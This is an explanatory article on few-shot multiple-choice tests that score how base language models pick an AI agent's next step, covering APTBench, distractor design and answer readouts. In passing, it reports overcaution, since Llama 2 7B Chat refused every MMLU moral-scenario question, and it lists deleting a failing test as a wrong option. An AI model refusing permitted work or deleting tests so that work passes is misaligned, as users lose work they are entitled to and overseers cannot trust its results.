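# Few-shot multiple-choice tests of next-step selection for base language models

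## Why is a base model tested with multiple-choice questions instead of run as an agent?

A few-shot multiple-choice test of next-step selection measures how well a language model can choose what an AI agent should do next. The evaluator takes a recording of an agent at work, stops it partway, lists several possible next steps and scores the model's choice. A few solved examples come before the question. Developers use such tests on base models, the product of the first and longest stage of training, because these models cannot yet work as agents and mostly score zero when given whole tasks to complete.

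### Base models and post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and fact but only continues the text it is given. Post-training turns it into the kind of model people use. According to Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, this second stage enables a model to follow instructions, fit human preferences and reason through complex problems, using capabilities it gained in pre-training.

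The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so we can see how much of their training produced the base model and how much came after. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of their two base models on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected maths, code and question-answering data (a phase called mid-training), then on another 100 billion rich in long documents. Producing this base model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine more days, with fine-tuning on example answers, then tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The stages overlap somewhat, since the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data. A modern base model may well have been trained on thousands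 of pages that look like an assistant answering a user.

### What an agent does, and where a base model goes wrong

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, sets the loop out formally for coding agents. The model receives a task prompt x and writes an action a₁, such as a command to open a file. The computer carries out the action and returns a result y₁. Prompt, action and result together become the text from which the model writes a₂, and so on until the task ends. Each action is thus a sample from the distribution

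π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁),

the model's probabilities for the next action given everything so far. A program called the harness, or scaffold, does the work around the model: it assembles the prompt, finds the action in the model's output, executes it and pastes the result back in. The full record of plans, actions and results in one run is a trajectory.

An agent harness can only execute tool calls written in a specified format. In a hypothetical task, a date-parsing function crashes on an empty string. The prompt begins with a system message listing the tools and the exact format for calling them, followed by the bug report. A post-trained model responds with a well-formed call that opens the right file. A base model treats the prompt as the start of a document and may continue it with anything that commonly follows such text. It might write a sensible paragraph about date parsing,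 then make up the output of a command that never ran and a thank-you from the user. Or it might start a tool call but leave out a bracket, so the harness finds no action to execute.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) counted such failures in the NVIDIA study *Before They Can Solve*. They connected base checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to a harness through a bridge that wrote the session out as plain text and ended it with a header announcing a tool call. On one checkpoint, 47.9% of the outputs continued in prose, and 56% of those contained a fabricated tool result or user message. When they added a closing instruction to make exactly one edit, some outputs still contained no readable action, and 79% of those just repeated the instruction. These rates come from one bridge and partly from one checkpoint, so they illustrate the failures but are weak evidence of how common they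 are in general. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found models submitting work before editing any file and issuing the same command repeatedly.

The effect on scores is large. Yu and colleagues ran six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that counts a fix as correct if the project's tests pass. Each model started with only the task.

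| Base checkpoint | Tasks solved by the base model | Tasks solved after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Five of the base models score zero, so the run cannot distinguish between them, even though after post-training one solves four tasks in five and another fewer than two in five. The only score above zero is also misleading, because it ranks the Qwen model first when its post-trained version comes fourth. Yu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model was trained on more agent-formatted text. They did not test this, but it is plausible given what developers now put into pre-training data. Either way, the run mostly measures whether a model can operate the harness, not how well it fixes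 bugs.

### Who wants a score before post-training

Multiple-choice tests are mostly for the people paying for the training. A developer has to commit to one of several checkpoints or candidate data mixtures before putting in the compute, engineering and evaluation needed to see how it performs as an agent. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), one of the first benchmarks to turn agent runs into questions for base models, argues that changing a model's core abilities after pre-training is expensive and often works badly, so a warning is most useful while the data mix and architecture can still be changed.

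Companies that build on other people's base models face the same choice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 before training its Composer 2 agent. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team tested how well each model predicted Cursor's own code, how well it knew programming libraries, and whether it could reproduce a file after a long series of edits. None of these tests ran the base model as an agent. The team picked Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Size alone would have been a poor guide, since Li and colleagues report a case in which a 4-billion-parameter base model overtook a 7-billion-parameter one after reinforcement learning on both, as their pre-training test had predicted.

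Some developers briefly post-train each candidate base model and test the result, at least on a small scale. But Qin and colleagues object that fine-tuning each checkpoint adds cost and changes the model being tested. A single quick recipe could also make one checkpoint look better than it is and another look worse, since Ettinger and colleagues had to try several learning rates and other settings for Olmo 3 to find what suited a given base model. The ordinary tests of knowledge, maths and short programs are cheap to run, but their scores correlate only weakly with later agent performance.

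Safety evaluators have their own reason for using these tests. Anyone who has the weights of an openly released base model can post-train it, so its behaviour at release is a poor guide to what it might do a few months later. Their need is also harder to meet than a developer's. A developer choosing between two checkpoints only has to know which will turn out better, which is why Yu and colleagues judge their tests largely by rank order. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous has to know how capable it will become, and a correct ranking may not establish that.

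### Three ways around the problem

One option is to measure the probability a base model gives to a successful agent's actions, without having the model generate anything. This is usually reported in bits per byte (BPB), which is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the recorded action, divided by the action's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. At 0.1 bits per byte, a 100-byte command totals 10 bits, so the model gave that exact command a probability of about one in a thousand. The measure is smooth and gives a usable signal even for models so small that their multiple-choice answers are no better than guesses, which is why Ettinger and colleagues rely on it for small-scale experiments. There is some evidence that it matters for later training. Cursor gave one smaller model three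 different amounts of extra pre-training on code and found that lower loss, which is the same kind of quantity, went with higher reward in an identical reinforcement-learning run.

Likelihood scores don't distinguish well between right and nearly right answers. Yu and colleagues point out that two patches can differ by one character and get almost the same score, even though only one passes the tests. A model also gets no credit if it would have fixed the bug in a different way.

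Another approach is to keep the real task and adapt the harness to the model. In ASAP, a framework by Qin and colleagues, the base model continues a plain-text log that opens with a few steps from another model's run. Base models have solved real tasks this way. Of the three approaches, only this one lets researchers observe the base model exploring, editing and recovering from mistakes. However, the score depends on the harness as well as the model. One Qwen model went from 21.85% to 32.95% on the same benchmark when the team replaced one adapted harness with another. The approach also requires a working copy of each software project and repeated runs of its tests. Once the material for the other two methods has been prepared, they need only the model's probabilities or a short answer.

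The remaining option is to turn the recorded run into multiple-choice questions. The model reads the trajectory up to some point and picks the next step from a list, so it does not have to follow a tool format and cannot derail the session. However, it never acts or has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes, and it only has to recognise a good step that someone else has written.

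Li and colleagues argue that a base model's ability to recognise better responses should predict how well it acts after post-training. Common post-training methods start from the base model's probabilities and shift them towards better responses, so a model that already rates the better response above the worse one needs less change and should perform better afterwards. Yu and colleagues rely on a related idea, that post-training mostly selects behaviour to which the base model already gives some probability. How far this holds is disputed. If reinforcement learning only concentrated probability on solutions the model could already reach, its average score would rise while its best result over many attempts stayed the same. Cursor saw both rise during the training of Composer 2, and concluded that training was also widening the range of problems the model could solve. To the extent that this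 is right, no test of the base model can capture everything that post-training will add.

### The question format

The few-shot multiple-choice format is older than its use in agent research. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a base model, could do many new tasks without further training if the prompt contained a few solved examples. Later that year Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions across 57 subjects, and few-shot prompting became the usual way to run it. Most models available to evaluate then were base models. Post-trained assistants have since taken over everyday use, but base models are still tested this way because the examples show them what an answer looks like, so they write a letter instead of an essay. Qin and colleagues note that most benchmarks for base models still consist of multiple-choice or completion items, usually with examples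 in the prompt, and they put three examples before most of their own items.

An example question with its answer filled in is called a demonstration. A k-shot prompt contains k demonstrations, and "few-shot" means that k is small.

For the date-parsing bug, suppose the recorded agent has reproduced the crash, opened the file and found the line that reads the first character of the string. A question about its next step might offer these options:

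- A. Submit the work.
- B. Add a check for an empty string before that line.
- C. List the files in the repository again.
- D. Delete the test that passes in an empty string.

The option marked correct, here B, is the key, and the other three are distractors. Ideally, each distractor is a mistake that a weak agent would make, as all three are here.

A model that picked letters at random would still get some questions right, and its expected score is called the chance level. For a question with m options and one correct answer, the chance level is 1/m, which is 25% for four options and 50% for two. If a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, its chance level is the average of 1/m over all the questions. The chance level is therefore well above zero, in contrast to the zeros in the table above, and a score of 30% on four-option questions is only five percentage points better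 than guessing.

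## How does a recorded agent run become a multiple-choice question?

In the basic method, the test builder takes a run that ended in success, cuts it after some step T, and uses the agent's step T+1 as the correct answer. The builder then writes some worse steps, shuffles them in with the real one, and has a person check the result. APTBench, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, follows this method closely for web research and varies it for other kinds of work. Most of the difficulty is in writing the worse steps, because they have to be wrong in a way that a model shouldn't be able to detect without following the run.

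### Earlier next-step choices

Some early examples of letting a language model pick an agent's next step from a list come from robotics. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". For each skill, the base model PaLM gave the probability of the skill's description as the next line of a plan. SayCan multiplied this by an estimate of the chance that the robot could carry out the skill from where it stood. The robot performed the skill with the highest product, SayCan added it to the plan, and the process repeated until "done" had the highest product.

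SayCan's prompt opened with 17 solved plans. On 50 test instructions in a text-based simulator, the system planned 88% correctly with those examples and 10% with none. Much of that gap came from failing to end plans at the right point. When the system didn't have to end the plan itself, it got just over half right without any examples.

Comparing the probabilities of whole descriptions tends to favor short ones, because each added word lowers a description's probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Robots That Ask For Help* by turning the choice into a lettered question. A language model proposed four next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and a program added a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then chose a letter. If more than one option remained likely enough, the robot asked a person.

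Both systems used the choice to steer a robot. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used it as a test, built from recordings of people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. At each step, the model was given the task, the current page and the person's actual previous actions, and had to find the right element to click or fill in. A typical page had over a thousand elements, so a small model narrowed them down to 50, and a larger one chose among those five at a time, with "None" as an extra option. Flan-T5, a small Google model that the team had fine-tuned on the task, found the right element 43.6% of the time when it picked from options and 20.2% when it had to write the element out.

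Deng and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three demonstrations. GPT-3.5 often chose "None" on the grounds that the task couldn't be finished on the current page. That was true, but the question was only about the next step.

Scoring each step separately, with the correct history in place, is more lenient than requiring the whole task to be right. The model with the best step score on new tasks got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of tasks right from start to finish. APTBench also scores each next-step question separately, with the correct history in place.

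### What APTBench contains

APTBench has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on "deep research", in which an agent searches the web and writes up what it finds. Qin and colleagues group the questions by the ability they test. Planning questions are about what to do next or how to organise a whole task. Action questions are about carrying it out, for example by writing the exact command or the final answer. Atomic questions test a narrower skill, such as locating a bug or citing a source, that a particular kind of work depends on.

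| Question | Ability | Number | Correct answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation plan | Planning | 437 | Steps from the project's README file | The same steps reordered, with one missing, or with a harmful one added |
| Next installation command | Action | 1,084 | Next command in the README | None; the model writes the command |
| Installation error | Atomic | 147 | Fix from a popular reply to a user's problem | Altered versions of the fix |
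| Next step in fixing a bug | Planning | 243 | The agent's next plan | The agent's plans from later steps |
| Next command in fixing a bug | Action | 241 | The agent's next command | None; the model writes the command |
| Bug location, fix or test | Atomic | 1,575 | Taken from the human-written fix and test | Other passages of code; patches that failed |
| Next research step | Planning | 1,031 | The agent's next plan and tool call | Five worse steps from a language model |
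| Short research answer | Action | 350 | The verified answer | None; the model writes the answer |
| Report outline | Planning | 298 | A reference outline | Outlines with parts swapped, missing or added |
| Finished report | Action | 214 | A report by a commercial research agent | Three versions with flaws added |
| Citation | Atomic | 362 | Statements that a web page supports | Statements that it does not support |

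Only two rows, the next research step and the next step in fixing a bug, test next-step selection in the strict sense. Together they have 1,274 questions, about a fifth of the total. Another 1,060 questions, part of the row on bugs, contain no run, and the model instead reads a bug report and picks the test that would reproduce the bug. An average over the software questions therefore mixes next-step selection with a good deal of ordinary code reading.

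### Collecting runs that worked

The quality of the answer key depends on the run it comes from, so Qin and colleagues kept only successful runs. For research questions with a definite answer, they gave difficult queries from an existing benchmark, InfoDeepSeek, to agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model discarded runs whose final answer differed from the reference. People then checked that the answer followed from what the agent had found, since a model can search badly and still answer correctly from memory. For bug fixing, the team used published runs from the SWE-smith collection, in which every step has a written thought and an action.

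The team built the other questions from software instructions and finished reports instead of step-by-step agent records. Installing research software leaves no agent record, so they collected 489 code repositories from recent machine-learning conferences and treated each README, the file that explains how to install and use the software, as the record of a person following it. They chose recent repositories to reduce the chance that a model had already seen them in training. For open-ended research, they used commercial agents that reveal only the finished report, so those questions are about whole reports and outlines rather than individual steps.

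Qin and colleagues turn every step of a successful research run into a question, with the agent's step as the correct answer. A successful run can still contain poor steps, such as a useless search or rereading a file, and any such steps are also marked correct.

Yu and colleagues avoid this in their newer test for coding agents by choosing where to cut. They replay a successful run and look for the first change to the code after which the project's tests pass. Let C be the steps that change code, P≤T all the changes up to step T, and V a function that is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The decisive step is then

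T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1}.

The question stops just before T*, and the key is the action that makes the tests pass. In the hypothetical date-parsing bug, that would be the step that adds the check for an empty string. The tests show that this key works, but choosing it this way leaves out questions about reproducing the crash or finding the right file, which is much of what a coding agent does. The method also wouldn't carry over easily to web research, where no test suite can confirm that a search was a good idea.

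### Making the wrong options

A language model writes the distractors for research steps. Qin and colleagues give it the query, the correct answer, the run so far and the true next step, and it returns five wrong steps. Each option consists of a plan and the tool call that goes with it. The instructions depend on what the agent really did next:

- If it searched, a distractor may open a page that doesn't help, jump ahead to a later part of the problem, end the task, or repeat a search that has already done its job.
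- If it opened a page, a distractor may open an unrelated page, skip the reading and search for the next thing, end the task, or repeat an earlier search.
- If it ended the task, a distractor may open another page or go on searching.

In all three cases, a distractor can also combine a sensible plan with a broken tool call, such as one with a wrong parameter name. For searches and page visits, a distractor can instead use a valid call with search terms or an address that doesn't fit the plan.

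The instructions also forbid distractors that give themselves away by describing their own fault, so "ending the task" is acceptable but "ending the task prematurely" is not. They also forbid rewordings of the correct step, such as the same search with slightly different keywords. The first rule is easy to follow, but the second requires the language model to judge whether a different step would also have worked, which is roughly the skill the finished question is supposed to test.

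For installation plans, the team asks a language model to damage the correct plan by putting a step before one it depends on, leaving out an essential step, or adding a harmful one. The model under test sees the project's folder structure and the libraries each file imports, but not the README, and has to work out which plan fits. I expect the options to have one weakness. Every wrong plan is an edited copy of the right one, so the right one most resembles all the others, and a model could in principle find it by comparing the options, without understanding the project.

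Questions about installation errors use the same kinds of damage. The team started with 640 closed discussions in which users had reported problems and at least one reply had received likes. They kept the 147 that were about installation and had a working solution.

For questions about bug-fixing plans, the key is the agent's next thought, slightly rewritten, and the distractors are thoughts from later steps of the same run. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the key is to run the reproduction script again to see whether the bug is gone, and one distractor is to check whether the changes affect other tests. This method takes little work, and all the options sound alike because the same agent wrote them. But a later step in a successful run is often a good step, and sometimes there is no strong reason it couldn't come now. Agents also repeat themselves, and Yu and colleagues found a question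 in which the key and a distractor were identical.

Failed patches are more reliable distractors because they have been tested. Several language models try to fix a bug, the team runs the tests, and the patches that fail become the distractors. For questions about tests, the distractors are tests that failed to reproduce the bug. The key in both cases is the human-written original from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of bug reports as SWE-bench Verified. The key therefore differs in style from the distractors, which language models wrote.

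Yu and colleagues narrow that difference by taking the correct answer from an agent's run as well. Other language models propose actions at the same point in the run, and a proposal becomes a distractor only if the tests still fail after it. The method produced 576 four-option questions from 249 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 756 from 392 tasks in another coding benchmark, DeepSWE.

For questions about finished reports, a language model adds flaws to a good report, such as vague figures, reversed causes or muddled paragraphs. It keeps the length about the same so that length doesn't reveal the answer. Citation questions have six statements, up to three of which can be correct, so the model being tested may have to give several letters.

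People check the questions at the end. They missed many flawed ones, at least on the software side, where Yu and colleagues later judged 727 of 1,682 multiple-choice questions invalid.

### When the model writes the answer

APTBench has 1,675 questions without options, for which the model writes a command or a short answer itself. Qin and colleagues use this format where they consider the answer short and clear enough to need no distractors. They accept only exact matches for commands, reasoning that a tool call needs the right tool and precise arguments. They also dropped installation commands longer than 20 tokens, because a base model's output is too unstable at that length. A longer command gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and one wrong character is enough for the answer to be marked wrong.

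Exact matching can reject a reasonable answer even when the command is short. In one published example, the plan only mentions setting up the environment and installing the required dependencies. The commands so far end with `pip install omegaconf` and `pip install PyYAML`, and the correct answer is `pip install requests`. Nothing in the plan indicates that `requests` comes next. A model could know how to install Python software and still get no credit because it named another library that the project needs.

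### One question from start to finish

Qin and colleagues print one research run in full. The query is "At which agrarian university did the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 study?" (Abkhazia is a breakaway region of Georgia.) The agent has three tools: `web_search`, which takes a search text; `browse_website`, which takes an address and a question; and `task_complete`, which takes nothing. It needed three steps:

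1. The agent planned to find out who the president was and where he had studied, and searched for both at once. The results named Badra Gunba, who had won the second round with 54.73% of the vote, but contained nothing about his education.
2. It planned to look up Gunba's education and searched for "Badra Gunba university education". According to two of the results, he entered the economics faculty of Abkhazian State University in 1998. According to two others, he graduated from an agrarian university in Saratov, Russia, in 2003.
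3. It ended the task.

The run also supplies an action question, in which the model reads all the search results and has to write the answer, "Saratov State Agrarian University". One result gives the longer name "Saratov State Vavilov Agrarian University". A model that copied this name would fail the exact match, so the team also reports ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

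Each of the three steps can be the keyed answer to a planning question. If the run is cut after step 2, the keyed answer is to end the task, and opening one of the biographies counts as a mistake. A cautious agent might have opened one because the results mention two universities, but the word "agrarian" in the query settles the matter.

If the cut comes after step 1 instead, the model has the query, the first search and its results, and the correct answer is the second search. In the table below, only option D comes from the recorded run. The other five are invented examples that follow the published rules for a search step, and the order of the options is also invented.

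| Option | Plan | Tool call | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search for the winner of the 2025 election | `web_search`, text: "Abkhazia presidential election 2025 winner" | The first search already found this |
| B | End the task | `task_complete` | The query has no answer yet |
| C | Search for Badra Gunba's education | `web_search`, text: "Adgur Ardzinba university education" | The search is for the losing candidate |
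| D | Search for Badra Gunba's education | `web_search`, text: "Badra Gunba university education" | Nothing; this is the key |
| E | Read the announcement of the election result | `browse_website`, with the announcement's address and the question "Who won?" | The page doesn't help with the query |
| F | Search for Badra Gunba's education | `web_search`, query: "Badra Gunba university education" | The parameter should be "text", not "query" |

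The model sees everything except the last column. With six options, the chance level is 1/6, or about 16.7%.

The distractors test different things. To reject A, B and E, a model must understand how far the search has got. To reject C, it must read the names carefully. Option F has the right plan and the right search terms, and a model can rule it out only by comparing the call with the tool definitions. Choosing F is a real mistake, since the call would probably fail, but the mistake has little to do with planning.

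Small changes to a distractor can also give the question a second good answer. The first search returned an explainer on who was who in the election. If option E had opened that page, it might have been as good a step as D, because a profile of the candidates could easily mention where Gunba studied.

The last job is to put the question into a prompt that a base model can continue. Three demonstrations come first, each with its own query, run, tool definitions, options and answer. The real question follows in exactly the same layout. In outline, with invented letters for the demonstrations, the prompt looks like this:

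```
[Demonstration 1: request, question, run, tools, options]
The corrected next step should be (B)

[Demonstration 2: request, question, run, tools, options]
The corrected next step should be (F)

[Demonstration 3: request, question, run, tools, options]
The corrected next step should be (A)

[Request to pick the most reasonable next step]
[The query about the president elected in Abkhazia]
[Step 1 and its search results]
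[Definitions of the three tools]
[Options A to F]
The corrected next step should be (
```

The word "corrected" comes from the benchmark. The prompt ends with the open bracket, and in each demonstration a letter follows that bracket, so a model that continues the pattern will write a letter next.

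## How is the model's choice read from its output?

After reading the prompt up to the open bracket, a language model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. The evaluator needs a rule, or readout, that turns those probabilities into one of the options. Three readouts are in common use. They can give different answers for the same model on the same question, and on coding questions they also produce different rankings of the models.

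### The three readouts

The most direct readout lets the model write and then searches the text for a letter. Qin and colleagues run APTBench with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token:

tⱼ = argmaxₜ p(t | u, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁).

Here u is the whole prompt, including the demonstrations, the run and the list of options. A parser, usually a few text patterns, then extracts the letter from the model's output.

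Label scoring skips the writing. The evaluator looks up the probability of each option's letter as the next token and takes the largest:

ℓ̂ = argmax p(ℓ | u), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D, E, F}.

This rule ignores every other token, so it returns an answer even when the model would have written something else.

Option-text scoring does without letters. The evaluator usually leaves out the list of options, puts the text of one option where the answer would go, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For an option y with tokens y₁ to yₙ after a context x,

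log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

The evaluator repeats this for each option, and the highest total wins. As with SayCan's skill descriptions, this favours short options, so evaluators often divide the total by the number of tokens or the number of bytes. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the version per byte is the same bits per byte (BPB) that evaluators use on recorded actions:

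BPB(y | x) = −(1/|y|) Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where |y| is the option's length in bytes. The option with the lowest value wins. Some benchmarks use perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token and so picks the same option as the average itself. The base-model version of *BeyondRetrievalBench*, a test of memory over long inputs, scores its options by perplexity or log-probability for this reason: the model doesn't have to follow any instruction about how to answer.

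The table below uses the question about the Abkhazian president's university to show how far the readouts can diverge. The byte counts come from each option written out as a plan and a tool call, but the token counts and probabilities are invented. "Total bits" is −log₂ P(y | x), so a lower number means a more probable text.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens | Bytes | Total bits | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
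|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Search again for the election winner | 0.06 | 24 | 105 | 22 | 0.92 | **0.21** |
| B. End the task | 0.04 | 7 | 29 | **14** | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| C. Search for the losing candidate's education | 0.12 | 29 | 90 | 31 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| D. Search for Gunba's education (the key) | **0.34** | 26 | 87 | 26 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| E. Open the announcement of the result | 0.05 | 55 | 151 | 36 | **0.65** | 0.24 |
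| F. As D, with a wrong parameter name | 0.27 | 26 | 88 | 29 | 1.12 | 0.33 |

Label scoring picks D. The raw total picks B, whose text is about 4,000 times as probable as D's, mostly because it is so short. The average per token picks E, which contains a long web address from the search results. Once the model starts copying the address, each further token is almost certain, which pulls the average down. The average per byte picks A, which consists of long, ordinary words that already appear in the query. None of these text scores picks D, although D does beat C and F, which share its plan and nearly all of its tool call. Option-text scoring works best when options are this similar.

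The result for generated text depends on the parser. If the most probable token is D, the model writes "D)". A base model then continues the document, perhaps inventing a new request and answering it with "(A)". A parser that takes the first answer letter returns D, and one that takes the last returns A.

### Competition between phrasings

Besides length, scoring an option by its text has another problem: an option can score low because the model gives probability to other wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person picks "Whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, which leaves little for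 the rarer phrase. GPT-3 also scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

Their correction subtracts the probability that the option would have anyway:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀),

where x₀ is a short neutral text such as "the answer is:". An option then scores well if the question makes it much more probable than it was before. Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 without demonstrations. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

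| Test | Raw total | Average per token | Corrected for phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings for a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction scored highest on most of their tests, but each rule scores highest at least once in this table, and the gap between the best and the worst is as large as 25 points. An evaluator could therefore change a model's score substantially just by switching rules. On HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, GPT-3 got 43.5% without seeing the passage, by choosing the ending that was most probable after the neutral text.

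An agent's next step leaves more room for this competition than a one-word answer does, because a programmer can write the same fix in many ways and each takes some of the probability. The correction may not help much either. Suppose option E would take 150 bits to encode after a neutral text, because nothing there suggests that particular web address, and D would take 90. The search results reduce the total by 114 bits for E and only 64 for D, so the corrected score also picks E. This score favors text that the model can copy from the run, whether or not copying it is a good next step.

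### What the open bracket does

Label scoring works only if the model is about to write a letter, so it matters that APTBench's prompts stop at an open bracket. If they stopped before the bracket, a model could reasonably continue with "a search for", and the probabilities of the letters at that point would mean very little.

Yu and colleagues measured a similar effect when they ran base models in a harness. They added the opening characters of a tool call to the end of the prompt, so the model's first token fell inside the call. In a small trial on eight recorded runs, the share of outputs with a readable action rose from 27% to 50%, but half still failed. An open bracket should do better on multiple-choice questions, because a listed letter is much easier to write than a tool call.

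The characters around the letter also matter, because many tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. The plain letter normally follows an open bracket, while the letter with a space normally follows "Answer:". An evaluator who looks up the wrong token is likely to find a low probability, even for the answer the model favors. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested this on MMLU without demonstrations. Accuracy rose for every model when the space and the letter formed one token, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the top model.

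*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) documents a related failure. The evaluator compares a fixed set of options that are not letters, but the model's most probable token across the whole vocabulary is often an answer letter. This happened on most items for five checkpoints from the Qwen3, Phi-3 and SmolLM2 families. For two other checkpoints, a missing space caused the mismatch. Falcon's most probable token was always one of the options, but roughly 47% of the probability was on other tokens.

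Label scoring always returns an answer, so it hides cases where the model was unlikely to write any of the labels. In the Abkhazia table, the probabilities of the six letters add up to 0.88, so the choice of D reflects most of the model's probability. If they added up to 0.02, label scoring would still choose a letter. Reporting this sum along with the score would reveal the problem with almost no extra work, since the evaluator already has the probabilities.

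Label scoring doesn't fit questions with several correct answers. APTBench's citation questions have up to three correct statements out of six, which gives 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 possible answers, so the model has to write its answer out. In the Chinese version of these questions, two of the smallest models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM-3B, scored 0.53%, which is one question in 189. They may have misjudged the statements or habitually stopped after writing one letter, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

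### When the parser finds no answer

Using generated text avoids the problem of ignored probability, because the evaluator sees what the model wrote, but parsing that text can introduce errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often text patterns failed to find any answer. On MMLU, the rate was 2.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 21.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one, and 94.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the rate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 47.4%.

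Evaluators deal with these failures in different ways, and each way gives a different score. Suppose a parser can read 80% of a model's answers to six-option questions and half of those are right:

- If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score is 40%.
- If the evaluator replaces them with random guesses, as *ABCD* (2026) does, the expected score is about 43%.
- If the evaluator drops them, the score is 50%.

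Dropping unreadable answers is reasonable only if the questions that produced them are no harder than the rest. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average, though some of these were missing the model's stated confidence rather than its answer. Counting unreadable answers as wrong combines the ability to choose the next step and the ability to keep to a format in one score, and post-training will fix a base model's formatting.

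One score in APTBench looks like a failure of this kind. When asked to write the next command in fixing a bug, GLM-4.5 got 0.00%, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 26.97% and even Qwen3-1.7B got 17.84%. A large model that gets none of 241 questions exactly right is probably writing its commands in a form that the exact-match rule rejects. Poor handling of long text, which Qin and colleagues blame for weak results on their longest questions, may also contribute.

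More elaborate parsers don't eliminate errors. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) added "So the correct choice is" to the prompt, let the model write ten more tokens and applied twelve patterns in turn, but errors in finding the letter were still common. A second language model can also read the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) takes GPT-4o mini's reading as final and uses text patterns as a fallback.

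For base models, it is often more effective to stop generation once the model has answered. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a method for evaluating base models on ordinary knowledge and maths tests, replaces the usual instructions with a plain layout. Each demonstration starts with "Problem:" and continues with "Solution:", and the test question ends at "Solution:". Generation stops as soon as the model writes "Problem:" again, so an invented next question never reaches the parser.

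On six maths and reasoning tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.48% with an ordinary instruction, 12.06% with the instruction and demonstrations, 15.78% with the plain layout alone, and 36.88% with a new prompt that combined the plain layout and demonstrations. Better parsing explains only part of the gain, since the model also produced far more correct answers with the new prompt. To estimate how many answers were correct whatever their form, the team had a language model judge them. On one set of maths exam problems, the judge accepted 4.94% of the answers given under the ordinary instruction, and an automatic checker had found about one in twenty of those. With the new prompt, the judge accepted 24.42%, and the checker found nearly all of them.

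### First tokens and written answers in post-trained models

Much of the research on readouts compares the letter that label scoring picks with the letter the model then writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, did this for six post-trained models, using MMLU questions without demonstrations and requesting a single letter. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two readouts differed on 51.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by written answer but 34.9% by label scoring. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on 9.0%, and the accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

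The disagreements came largely from behavior learned in post-training. A chat model may begin its answer with "Sure", or refuse to answer, as Llama 2 7B Chat did on every MMLU question about moral scenarios. On survey questions, simple string matching identified the chosen option in the written answers only 55% of the time, so Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 99%.

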